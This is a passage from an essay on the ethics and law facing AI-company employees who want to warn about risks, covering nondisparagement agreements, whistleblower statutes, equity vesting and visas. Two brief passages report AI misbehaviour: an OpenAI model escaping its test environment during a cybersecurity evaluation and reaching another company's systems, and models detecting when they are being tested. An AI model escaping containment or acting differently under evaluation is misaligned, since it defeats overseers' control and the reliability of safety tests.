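Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede anyone from contacting the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke the rule. They alleged that the nondisparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to waive government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports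 and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its exit process.

The rule would help Paul if his company had told investors that it ran the tests, because he could then report a possible fraud. If it had told them nothing about testing, he might have no securities violation to report, however dangerous the model was.

The National Labor Relations Board is the federal agency that enforces employees' right to act together over their working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), it held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with overly broad confidentiality and nondisparagement terms. Employees have the right to act together whether or not they belong to a union, according to Thompson Coburn's *Employer-Friendly NLRB Change Seemingly on the Horizon* (2026), but supervisors do not, which probably excludes many senior researchers. The right covers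 safety at work, so an engineer who says overwork is making the testing team ill has a good claim to protection, but one who says the model could help terrorists probably doesn't.

The decision may also be overturned. In February 2025, the board's acting general counsel withdrew the memo on enforcing it, although a judge at the agency still relied on the decision in May 2026, according to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026). Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* explains that the board itself applied the decision in April 2026 because it lacked the three-member majority it traditionally requires to overturn a precedent. The Senate has since confirmed a third Republican member, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. In September, the new majority overturned its first precedent, which concerned the discipline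 of workers who lose their temper during protests, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* notes that the current general counsel put severance agreements first on her list of precedents to challenge when a suitable case arises. Somebody who turns down an agreement today in reliance on the decision may find it overturned by the time the board hears the case.

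California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with AI directly. It protects warnings about danger only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify. A product engineer who comes across a danger may know as much about it as a safety researcher and still have no protection under the act.

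But SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the act, which requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. If Paul's company had promised the tests in its published plan, and risk assessment had been part of his job, he could have reported the skipped tests to the attorney general without having to prove that a catastrophe was likely. He would have been wise to do so before he resigned, since the act is written for employees.

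The EU's directive is broader in some ways. People cannot sign away their rights under it, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. That act requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so skipping a test might be a breach. The directive also protects people who go to the public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger, or if they have already reported the problem and nobody has acted. Under British law, a worker can report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety even if nobody has broken the law, and a contract term that tries to prevent this is void. This matters for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

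US law still doesn't cover most worries about AI safety, because the most serious risks are often not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They think it's unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

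The bill in the last row of the table would fill much of this gap. Workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, more than a year after Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it. Sayidali and colleagues report that Grassley and another senator proposed nearly identical terms that month as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, and extended them to contractors.

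The bill has wide support, including a letter from 22 groups described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but Congress might want something in exchange for passing it. The Great American AI Act, a draft from two members of the House, combines whistleblower protections with a three-year limit on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Transparency International U.S. (2025) had already opposed any such trade in a letter from a coalition of whistleblower groups. Even without a trade, an employee who posted a warning on social media could not safely assume that a law about reports to the government would cover the post.

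### Does the promise bind?

Suppose no law protects Paul if he talks to a journalist, and he keeps quiet. He might say that he gave his word, which is a justification, or that the company would have sued him, which is an excuse. The more the company threatened him to get the promise, the weaker the justification and the stronger the excuse. If it got his signature by threatening to take away equity he had already earned, he owes it little loyalty but has good reason to believe it would punish him. Someone who signed without being threatened, in return for generous severance pay, has made a more binding promise and has less reason to call herself a victim.

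Paul may need neither defence. If newspapers have already reported the skipped tests and he has nothing to add, he probably does nothing wrong by staying silent. His silence becomes a problem when the danger is serious, he knows something the public does not, and speaking might help.

One view is that a promise to hide such a danger has no force, because Paul cannot sign away what he owes to other people. Another, which follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, is that the promise still counts but a stronger duty can outweigh it. On this view, Paul still owes it to the company to break the promise no more than necessary. He should go to a regulator before a newspaper if the regulator is likely to act, and describe the skipped tests without handing over the code.

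Ross's approach suits confidentiality agreements, which often protect the public as well as the company. For example, leaked test results might show a criminal how to misuse the model. A nondisparagement agreement protects only the company's reputation, and a company that has hidden a danger has no good claim to the reputation it would lose. If Paul can give his warning using only public facts, it is hard to see why his promise not to disparage the company should count at all against giving it.

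The company could reply that Paul may be mistaken, since another team may have run the tests after he left. It could add that if former employees could ignore a promise whenever they sensed danger, companies would get little from such promises. This is a strong argument for caution with confidential documents, because nobody can make a leak secret again. It is a much weaker argument against criticism, because the company can publish the test results to show that Paul was wrong, and defamation law already gives it a remedy for damaging falsehoods.

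### Signing at the start, signing at the end, and signing for money

OpenAI asked employees for a nondisparagement promise when they left, whereas Google DeepMind put one in its employment contracts, as Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) reported. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in DeepMind's London office, joined in May 2023. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that she knew "nothing" at the time about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. She resigned on 20 October 2026 and publicly criticised Google's military work, despite her lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she left because of current military contracts rather than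 speculative fears about future AI.

New recruits usually have more freedom to refuse the term, since they may have other offers and the company does not yet hold any of their equity. But they don't know what they are promising to hide. Departing employees know much more and often sign under greater pressure. Liguori did nothing wrong by signing a routine term before she had any complaint. Paul would be agreeing to conceal a danger he already knew about, so signing would be worse in his case, unless the pressure on him excuses it.

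When each person signed matters less once both have learned of a danger. Keeping quiet is then a new decision, and having signed innocently three years earlier cannot justify it. Liguori's promise was also a poor reason to stay silent about contracts that newspapers had already described.

Payment for signing raises a different problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, has said the company dismissed him just before his vesting cliff and offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed the exit papers. He refused. By his account, he would not otherwise have received this equity, whereas Kokotajlo believed he would lose equity he had already earned.

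Paid silence does no more harm than unpaid silence, but it is harder to excuse, because the person who keeps quiet gains from it and cannot plead a loss. The money also gives people a reason to persuade themselves that their worries were exaggerated. Severance pay is a less clear case, since someone who has just lost a job may need three months' wages for the rent. If she learns of the danger only after signing, speaking out might also mean repaying money she has already spent. Her need can excuse her silence for a while, but it does not give the company a right to her silence about a danger to others.

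### Silence compared with taking part

A nondisparagement agreement does not excuse helping to build something dangerous, because employees can still refuse inside the company. While Liguori was still at Google, she sent her team a letter about Project Nimbus, asked to discuss it at a meeting, and joined more than 600 colleagues in a petition against the Pentagon contract. A senior manager refused her request, and the company deleted some of the articles she posted, citing its rules on aggressive language. Her nondisparagement agreement does not explain why other employees did less inside the company.

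Silence usually needs less of an excuse than taking part. Paul lets the release go ahead by saying nothing, while Owen, who still works on the model, helps to move it forward. A threatened lawsuit might fully excuse Paul for not calling a journalist, but a similar loss would only partly excuse Owen for falsifying a test report. The difference shrinks if Paul is the only person outside the company who knows about the danger, because one call from him might do more good than Owen's resignation.

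Paul's excuse must also hold for as long as he stays silent. A former OpenAI employee who feared losing her equity had a good excuse in April 2024. By June, the company had promised not to cancel vested units and had released her from the nondisparagement clause, so she would have needed another reason to withhold criticism that revealed no confidential information.

A promise of silence doesn't excuse a lie. If a journalist asks Paul whether his old company is careful and he says yes when he believes it isn't, he has lied. Such a promise also creates a problem for people whose new job is to judge AI companies. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former staff who had gone to work for government AI safety institutes and might have promised not to criticise OpenAI. One commenter doubted that the promise would constrain them much, because officials already avoid criticising individual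 companies in public. Even if so, an official who has made such a promise should at least tell her employer, so that someone else can take over decisions about that company.

### How former staff broke the silence

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI workers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal.

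The letter asked companies to make four commitments:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

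The fourth request was the most contentious. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff reveal secrets whenever they judged it right, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. That would be a real loss, because safety researchers cannot warn anyone about a plan they never hear of. A company could reduce the risk of leaks by setting up the process described in the second request, since the signatories accepted that staff should use it first. But the letter did not settle who decides whether that process has failed.

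*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to find out which former employees were still bound by OpenAI's agreement. It estimated that more than 500 might have signed, found only five who had publicly reported their release, and invited anyone else who was free of the terms to say so. The idea came from the "warrant canary", a company's public statement that it has never received a secret government order for customer data, which it can remove if one arrives. Each person who confirmed being free would make the silence of the rest stronger evidence that they were still bound.

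The replies showed that 500 was a very rough figure, as several people on the list had never signed. OpenAI had released one former employee from the ban on criticism, but he thought he was still forbidden to admit that the ban had existed. He asked OpenAI's personnel department for permission to mention it, and got it. OpenAI told some people that it was releasing them and others that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is less reassuring because a company can change its intentions.

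In July 2024, after critics had asked about Anthropic's contracts, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had routinely put nondisparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. The practice was milder than OpenAI's, but McCandlish conceded that some agreements had left it unclear whether people could mention them.

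### What the companies promise, and who will help

Anthropic later made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. Under the October 2024 version, any nondisparagement clause it offers must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same month. In it, OpenAI affirms the right to make legally protected disclosures, which is less help to employees whose concerns the law doesn't protect them in disclosing.

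Google changed its position only in November 2026. After Liguori spoke out, colleagues checked their contracts and found similar lifetime clauses, according to Ette Media. Breese reported that a Google executive then told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. This statement helps former employees, but it covers only enforcement, and current employees who criticise Google in public still take a risk. Liguori had been prepared for Google to fire her, but told Breese that a possible lawsuit from one of the world's richest companies was different.

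Free advice can make that prospect less frightening. The law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the Right to Warn group without charge. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, helps people find lawyers, and Psst.org lets insiders store information securely while its lawyers look for others with similar concerns. Karl Koch, who in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) called such self-policing dangerous, runs an organisation that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously. An employee who is unsure whether a skipped test matters can ask about it without revealing company secrets.

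Money is harder to get. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, but the payment can take years, and the SEC pays nothing for exposing a danger that broke no securities law. A former employee with savings can consult a lawyer for an hour and may learn that the contract forbids much less than she feared. If she never asks, the contract is a weaker excuse for her silence, though she may still have good reason to fear for her career and her friends at the company.

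## Do unvested equity and very high pay coerce, or only tempt?

Paul can blame a contract for his silence, but Owen, the engineer fourteen months into a four-year grant, cannot. Nobody has threatened him, and before he took the job he read the terms that now keep him at the company. He has 34 months of shares still to vest and a salary he would struggle to match outside AI.

On most accounts of coercion, unvested equity that a worker would lose by quitting is an inducement. That judgment is less certain before a vesting cliff, when the company is holding back pay for work it has already received, and it changes if the company dismisses the worker for refusing a task. How much the equity discourages a worker from leaving depends mostly on where they would go next.

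### What AI companies pay

OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per worker in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). TechSpot noted that, after inflation, this is seven times what Google reported in 2003, the year before it went public, and 34 times the typical figure at 18 other large technology companies before they went public. In August 2025 OpenAI also gave some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars, according to CTech. The Verge reported that the company would pay these bonuses quarterly over two years, which gives people a reason to stay for the later payments.

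A few people receive far more. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years, then accepted when the company doubled it.

Anthropic's personnel costs exceed $100,000 per employee per month, a sum that probably includes stock, according to Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). Staff held $232 billion of equity at the listing, an average of $43.9 million per employee. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not show how the awards are distributed, and that the total does not subtract tax or the roughly $5.2 billion that employees would have to pay to exercise their options.

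Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, cites CNBC for at least 400 employees above $100 million. If the estimate of 2,800 is right, the median holding is somewhere near $10 million, and a minority with very large stakes pulls up the average.

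Much of this still depends on staying. On the day of the listing, people had not yet worked long enough to keep about 1.03 billion of the restricted stock units. At the listing price, those were worth

1.027 billion × $83 ≈ $85 billion,

or about $16 million per employee on average. Some of the options may be unvested too, so the full amount at stake could be higher.

The lock-up delays the sale of the rest. Fore reports that 35% of employees' stock becomes eligible for sale only after the company publishes its 2026 results. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, expected OpenAI to list in 2027, so its staff would wait longer for a public market. Current and former OpenAI staff eventually sold $6.6 billion of shares in the tender offer that the company was planning in August 2025.

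### The disappearing cliff

In April 2025, OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from the standard twelve months to six, and in December it told employees it would eliminate the cliff. Nusca (2025) reports in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff the company wanted new employees to take risks without fearing that they would be let go before receiving their first shares. She presumably meant risks on ambitious projects, but removing the vesting cliff also protects a new employee who objects to something in her fifth month.

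OpenAI more likely dropped its one-year vesting cliff to compete for staff. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, writes for Carta, which sells equity software. He describes the cliff as a retention device that startups have used for decades, and thinks OpenAI would rather risk a good researcher leaving after six months with a lot of money than fail to hire one. He doubts that most startups will follow. Pay for AI engineers had risen more than 30% in a year, while the average package for a new startup employee was half what it had been in 2022.

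The cliff matters a great deal in the first year and not at all later. To use invented figures, suppose Owen's grant was worth $4 million and vests monthly over four years, and the share price never moves. Each month he earns about $83,000 in shares. The table shows what he would keep if he left.

| Leaves after | Twelve-month cliff | Six-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $0 | $333,000 |
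| 8 months | $0 | $667,000 | $667,000 |
| 18 months | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

Leaving after 18 months forfeits $2.5 million under any of these terms. Leaving in month four under a six-month cliff forfeits everything.

The $1.5 million he would keep also makes it easier to refuse. If his family spends $100,000 a year, the money would last about 15 years, ignoring tax and assuming he could sell the shares. Generous pay constrains people most when they have earned little of it so far or have spent what they earned.

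### Leaving a company and leaving the industry

Now suppose that after 18 months a rival offers Owen a new $4 million grant on the same schedule, with no cliff. Over the 30 months his old grant had left to run, he would earn 30/48 of the new one, or $2.5 million, which is exactly what he would give up by leaving. He would lose no equity by moving to the rival, but if he took a job at a university or a charity he would lose the whole $2.5 million and a good part of his salary.

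So equity restrains somebody who objects to one company much less than somebody who objects to the whole industry. If Owen thinks his employer is careless and a competitor is careful, he can move to the competitor and stay rich. If he thinks nobody should be building these models yet, acting on that belief means giving up his unvested equity, and no competitor will compensate him for the loss.

Rivals cannot always replace a grant. They may not want an engineer known for refusing tasks, and they would have to match the current value of his shares, which can be far higher than when he joined. Anthropic's employees held options with an average exercise price of $2.91, so someone with unvested options on 100,000 shares at that price stood to gain about $8 million at the listing price of $83. Few employers would pay that to hire an ordinary engineer.

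How freely workers can leave for a competitor also depends on where they work. California does not enforce most noncompete agreements, but British courts can. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year while still paying them. Even with pay, a year is a long time to be away from this field, and a rival may not hold the job open.

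The best-known test of the idea came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly offered them jobs that matched their pay. Within five days of dismissing Altman, the board had agreed to take him back.

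If unvested equity kept people at OpenAI whatever their alternatives, far fewer would have signed the letter, so it is some evidence that a replacement offer makes unvested equity less of a barrier to leaving. But the staff were also protecting their equity. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt, so anyone who cared only about the money had a good reason to sign.

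Signing was also a much smaller step than leaving. Nobody had to move, and Business Insider later reported that many employees had never wanted to work for Microsoft. We do not know how many would have gone, or whether Microsoft would have matched the value of OpenAI shares as generously as the staff hoped.

Acting together also changed how much each worker stood to forfeit by resigning. An engineer who resigns alone forfeits shares in a healthy company, but if nearly everyone resigns, the company and its shares may be worth very little. If a mass departure would cut the share price by 80%, Owen's $2.5 million of unvested shares would be worth $500,000 whether he left or stayed, so he would forfeit only a fifth as much by leaving. A large group of workers who objected to a dangerous release could also forfeit less by resigning together, if they could organise in time. The workers in 2023,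 though, had an employer ready to take all of them and a chief executive they wanted back.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 in a long post on X, which had more than 115 million views within days. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*), and he thought neither of his employers was acting responsibly. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) presented his departure as part of a wider worry that AI could escape human control.

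He left Anthropic after four months with no vested stock. He told Axios' *Scoop* that staff had to stay for six months before any vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Coxon expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners in overseeing their models, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors and was not protesting a particular decision. He was also troubled that the models had become harder to monitor, because they now detected when someone was testing them and reasoned about it.

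The amount he gave up is not public. Under the invented $4 million grant, with the same monthly schedule and a six-month cliff, two more months of work would have brought him 6/48 of the shares, worth $500,000. He would have had to stay four years in total to get the rest. His choice is more striking because Anthropic had confidentially filed its draft listing papers in June, according to Parekh, and its shares began trading in November, about two weeks after his first shares would have vested.

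Axios contrasted Coxon with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested. The contrast is fair for his Anthropic equity, but he still had equity from OpenAI, which probably made it easier to give up a second fortune. He objected to the whole industry, so no rival could make up his loss, and he left anyway. A colleague with student debt and no shares from an earlier job would have needed more courage to do the same.

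His remaining OpenAI shares also complicate his statement that he had nothing to gain. He has no financial reason to praise Anthropic, but a sceptic could say that he benefits when OpenAI's main rival looks reckless. This objection is weaker because he criticised OpenAI at the same time.

### Andrew Ho

Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher. He was starting a company that would sell training data to the leading AI labs, so he was not refusing to help build AI. He thought models had improved quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, and that there was now a business in selling data for tasks that depend on judgement.

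The next morning, he posted on X advising his former colleagues to sell shares whenever a tender offer allowed it. He thought OpenAI's value could plausibly halve after a listing, but not double. He argued that cheaper competitors kept catching up, so the labs had to spend more and more on training to stay ahead, and that a small miscalculation could ruin a company with that much debt.

Ho could not follow his own advice. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he held about $700,000 in OpenAI shares, a "huge proportion" of his wealth, and could not legally sell them until the company had listed and the lock-up had ended. If the price halved before then, he would lose about $350,000 on paper.

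Ho was "stuck" with shares he could not yet sell, like anyone waiting out a lock-up, but the lock-up did not tie him to his job. Under the twelve-month cliff that OpenAI used until April 2025, by contrast, he would have left with no shares, and staying another four months would have been worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to him.

He probably gave up a lot of unvested stock. If his grant vested evenly over four years and the share price did not change, $700,000 vested after eight months implies a grant of about $4.2 million, of which he forfeited about $3.5 million. These contract terms are guesses, but they suggest that the shares he complained about were the smaller part of what he lost by leaving.

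Vested shares that nobody can sell somewhat discourage a different act, warning outsiders. If an owner's criticism lowers the share price by 1%, he loses $7,000 on a $700,000 holding, or $500,000 on a $50 million one. Few critics can move the price of a company as large as OpenAI, and Ho, who told the public that it was overvalued, was not deterred. Even so, all shareholders bear that loss because investors believe the warning, and the company has not threatened anyone.

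### Pay for next year or for last year?

If unvested shares are a benefit Owen has not yet earned, the company takes nothing that belongs to him when he leaves. But they may be pay for past work, in which case the company is withholding money he has already earned to keep him from leaving.

The case for treating unvested equity as a future benefit is that the contract offers shares in return for months of work, and Owen has not worked the remaining months. A teacher who resigns in June does not complain that the school has confiscated her September wages. People who leave companies ordinarily lose what has not vested, and everyone knows this when they join, so neither of Nozick's baselines makes the loss look like a threat. Owen is also far better off than if the company had never hired him.

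People who hold the rival view point out that many workers accept such jobs at a lower salary than they could get elsewhere because the equity makes up for it, and that recruiters quote the package as an annual figure. The work Owen and his colleagues did in their first 18 months may also have raised the share price. If the price has tripled, his unvested equity has grown from $2.5 million to $7.5 million, and he can reasonably feel that he helped create the extra $5 million.

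That last argument would also give investors, suppliers and former staff a claim on Owen's unvested shares, because they helped the company grow too, and they have no such claim. Owen would not have offered to give back part of his vested shares if the price had fallen. He agreed to a fixed number of shares for each month, so the rise in price means he earns more for the later months.

In most cases, whether unvested equity coerces or only tempts depends on the details of the vesting schedule. When shares vest monthly with no cliff, the shares for month 19 are part of that month's pay, and the company holds back nothing for months 1 to 18. When there is a cliff, someone who leaves before it gets no shares for the months they have already worked. OpenAI abolished its cliff, which removed the part of its vesting terms that most resembled delayed pay.

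Annual awards can bring the problem back. Suppose a manager tells Owen in January that he has earned $800,000 in shares for an excellent year, and that they will vest over the next four years. The company has described the award as a reward for past work but made it depend on future work. This resembles the bonus that Hana's employer paid every December. If Owen leaves a year later, he loses $600,000 of the award, and he can much more easily say that the company kept his pay.

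Even then, the company can fairly reply that Owen knew about the condition when he accepted the award. Wertheimer's test is whether the company would violate Owen's rights by keeping the shares, and it is hard to find a right to be paid sooner than the agreement provides. Some of these terms are unfair, particularly long cliffs, but unfair terms that people understand and accept are not usually coercive.

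A high salary raises fewer difficulties. If Owen resigns, he stops receiving it and stops doing the work. Living on a third as much may be painful, but his employer has not made him poorer than he would have been without the job. On Zimmerman's account, the salary could still be coercive if employers kept better alternatives from him. In 2010 Apple, Google and four other companies settled a US government case over agreements not to recruit one another's engineers. If AI companies had a similar pact, Owen could say they were keeping him in his job, but at present they are outbidding one another for him.

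### Dismissal just before vesting

So far Owen has been deciding whether to resign. Suppose instead that he is eleven months into a job with a twelve-month vesting cliff, and his manager asks him to sign a report saying the team ran tests it skipped. If he refuses, she will dismiss him before the end of the month.

If Owen had resigned, he would have chosen to leave on terms he knew. Here the company decides when he leaves, and it has chosen a date on which he loses $1 million that he has almost finished earning. It is also using that date to get something it has no right to ask for. The vesting schedule was meant to reward him for staying, and he is willing to stay. This is very close to Hana's case, and on Wertheimer's test it is probably coercion if Owen cannot afford the loss.

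American law generally lets an employer dismiss someone for almost any reason, but courts have made exceptions that could matter to a worker with unvested equity. In *Fortune v. National Cash Register* (1977), a salesman with 25 years' service was given notice on the first working day after he landed a $5 million order. The highest court in Massachusetts held that a company acts in bad faith if it dismisses someone to avoid paying a commission. The Supreme Court of California has been more cautious. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), it left room for a claim where dismissal is a pretext to cheat a worker out of a benefit to which he is clearly entitled, such as pay he has already earned. The company would answer that a worker has earned no equity before the vesting cliff.

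Owen may have a better claim under *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which the same court allowed a suit by an employee who said he was fired for refusing to join an illegal price-fixing scheme. A false safety report might well break a law. Owen would have much less protection if his manager asked for something reckless but legal, such as releasing the model a month early.

Without a cliff, an employee dismissed after eleven months would keep 11/48 of the grant, or about $917,000, and lose only the shares for months he had not worked. His manager could no longer increase the loss by dismissing him just before the cliff. Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI in 2024, just before his cliff, concerned the older, harsher terms.

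### Signing bonuses and California's new law

A company pays a signing bonus up front, but the employee may have to repay it if she leaves early. This can make it harder to leave than unvested shares of the same value would, because an employee who has put the bonus into a house has to find the cash elsewhere.

California's law on "stay-or-pay" contracts, Assembly Bill 692, forbids most terms that make workers owe their employer money because the job has ended. It applies to agreements signed since 1 January 2026. Companies can still reclaim signing bonuses, but only under certain conditions. The repayment terms must be in a separate agreement, and the worker must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The repayment period cannot exceed two years, the debt must shrink in proportion to the time worked, and the company cannot charge interest. The worker must also have the option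 to receive the bonus at the end of the period instead, with no risk of having to repay it.

An engineer who receives a $200,000 bonus with a two-year term and resigns after 18 months owes at most a quarter of it, $50,000. If the company dismisses her, it can reclaim nothing unless the dismissal was for misconduct. This helps protect an engineer who declines a task, though an employer could argue that refusing a lawful instruction was misconduct.

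The exception covers only payments made at the start of employment, so it excludes a retention bonus that a company pays existing staff in advance and wants back if they leave. But the company can keep the same incentive by paying the bonus after the retention period ends. The law also does not seem to affect unvested shares, because an employee who forfeits them owes nothing. California has therefore protected workers from having to pay to leave a job, but has done little to reduce what they give up by leaving.

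### Can an offer be too good?

Even if an offer doesn't coerce someone, it might impair their judgement. Researchers who pay volunteers for medical trials have worried for decades that a volunteer who badly wants the money will overlook a danger, or hide an illness that should have excluded him. The Belmont Report, which set out principles for American research ethics in 1979, describes undue influence as an offer of an "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward" to obtain compliance.

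The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks the worry about undue inducement is mostly misplaced, because a large payment for something acceptable is just a good deal. He counts an inducement as undue only if an excessive offer leads someone to judge badly and so risk serious harm. An ethics committee should already have rejected any trial with unreasonable risks, so a volunteer whose judgment is distorted by the money will at worst join a reasonable trial.

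This reply is much less reassuring about AI, because no independent committee has to approve an engineer's task before her employer pays her to do it. Research ethics also protects the volunteer from a bad bargain, whereas Owen's bargain may be excellent for him and bad for the public.

Researchers have tested whether large payments distort judgement. In a 2004 study, Scott Halpern and colleagues asked 126 patients with high blood pressure how willing they would be to join imaginary drug trials. Payments ranged from $100 to $2,000, and the risk of side effects from 10% to 30%. Higher payments made patients more willing to join, but did not weaken the deterrent effect of risk.

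People commit to nothing when they answer questions about imaginary trials, so Halpern and another group of colleagues later used real ones. In *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation* (2021), they randomly varied the incentive they offered people to enrol in two trials. One was about giving up smoking, with 654 participants, and the other about encouraging hospital patients to walk, with 642.

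| Trial | Payment offered | Share who agreed to join |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | $0 | 21.8% |
| | $200 | 35.9% |
| | $500 | 47.1% |
| Walking | $0 | 45.4% |
| | $100 | 48.1% |
| | $300 | 43.0% |

The researchers found no sign in either trial that higher payments made people who thought the trial risky less reluctant to join, as would be expected if money blinded them to danger. Better-paid people also spent no less time reading about the risks and understood the trial no less well. In the walking trial, the payments did not even persuade more people to join.

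In one of the two experiments in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (2024), the economist Sandro Ambuehl offered people $3 or $30 to eat insects. Before deciding, they could watch a video about why they might want to eat insects or one about why they might not. Those offered $30 chose the encouraging video more often. In the two experiments, which had 671 and 406 participants, a substantial minority made decisions that were bad for them, but higher payments did not make this worse in a way that would justify a cap on payments.

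Ambuehl also showed that the one-sided search can be rational. Someone who wrongly turns down $30 loses more than someone who wrongly turns down $3, so it makes sense to look harder for reasons to accept. This is a good defence of the insect eaters, since they alone suffer if they choose badly, but it works less well for an engineer like Owen. If he wrongly concludes that a model is safe, other people suffer most of the harm, and a search that is rational for his own finances may leave out the evidence that matters to them. For example, he might read his company's safety report closely and never read its critics.

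These experiments give little support to the claim that high pay stops people from understanding risks. They are more compatible with the possibility that it affects which risks people look into. The sums were also tiny compared with an AI researcher's equity grant, and the decisions took minutes, whereas an engineer has years to get used to a comfortable belief. A payment of $16 million may therefore not have the same effect as one of $500.

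Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about the people the money attracts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported his concern that employees were joining for the wrong reasons. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company began asking candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question is sensible, but candidates can guess the right answer, and many who give it will believe it. A harder question for someone with $10 million unvested is what they would do if the stock doubled and they came to think the work was wrong.

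## How tightly does a visa tie a worker to an AI company?

Owen can leave his company, join a rival and stay rich. Ines has less equity to lose, but she can live in the United States only while an employer, not necessarily her current one, sponsors her H-1B. How easily she can change employers depends mostly on how close she is to getting permanent residence (a "green card").

Equity makes resigning the most expensive way to refuse, but for a worker on a visa, being fired suddenly is usually worse than resigning. The worker can resign safely if another company has already filed the papers to employ them, but if they are fired without warning, they may have only weeks to find a company that will. A visa is therefore a stronger deterrent to declining a task than to joining a competitor.

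### From sponsorship to a green card

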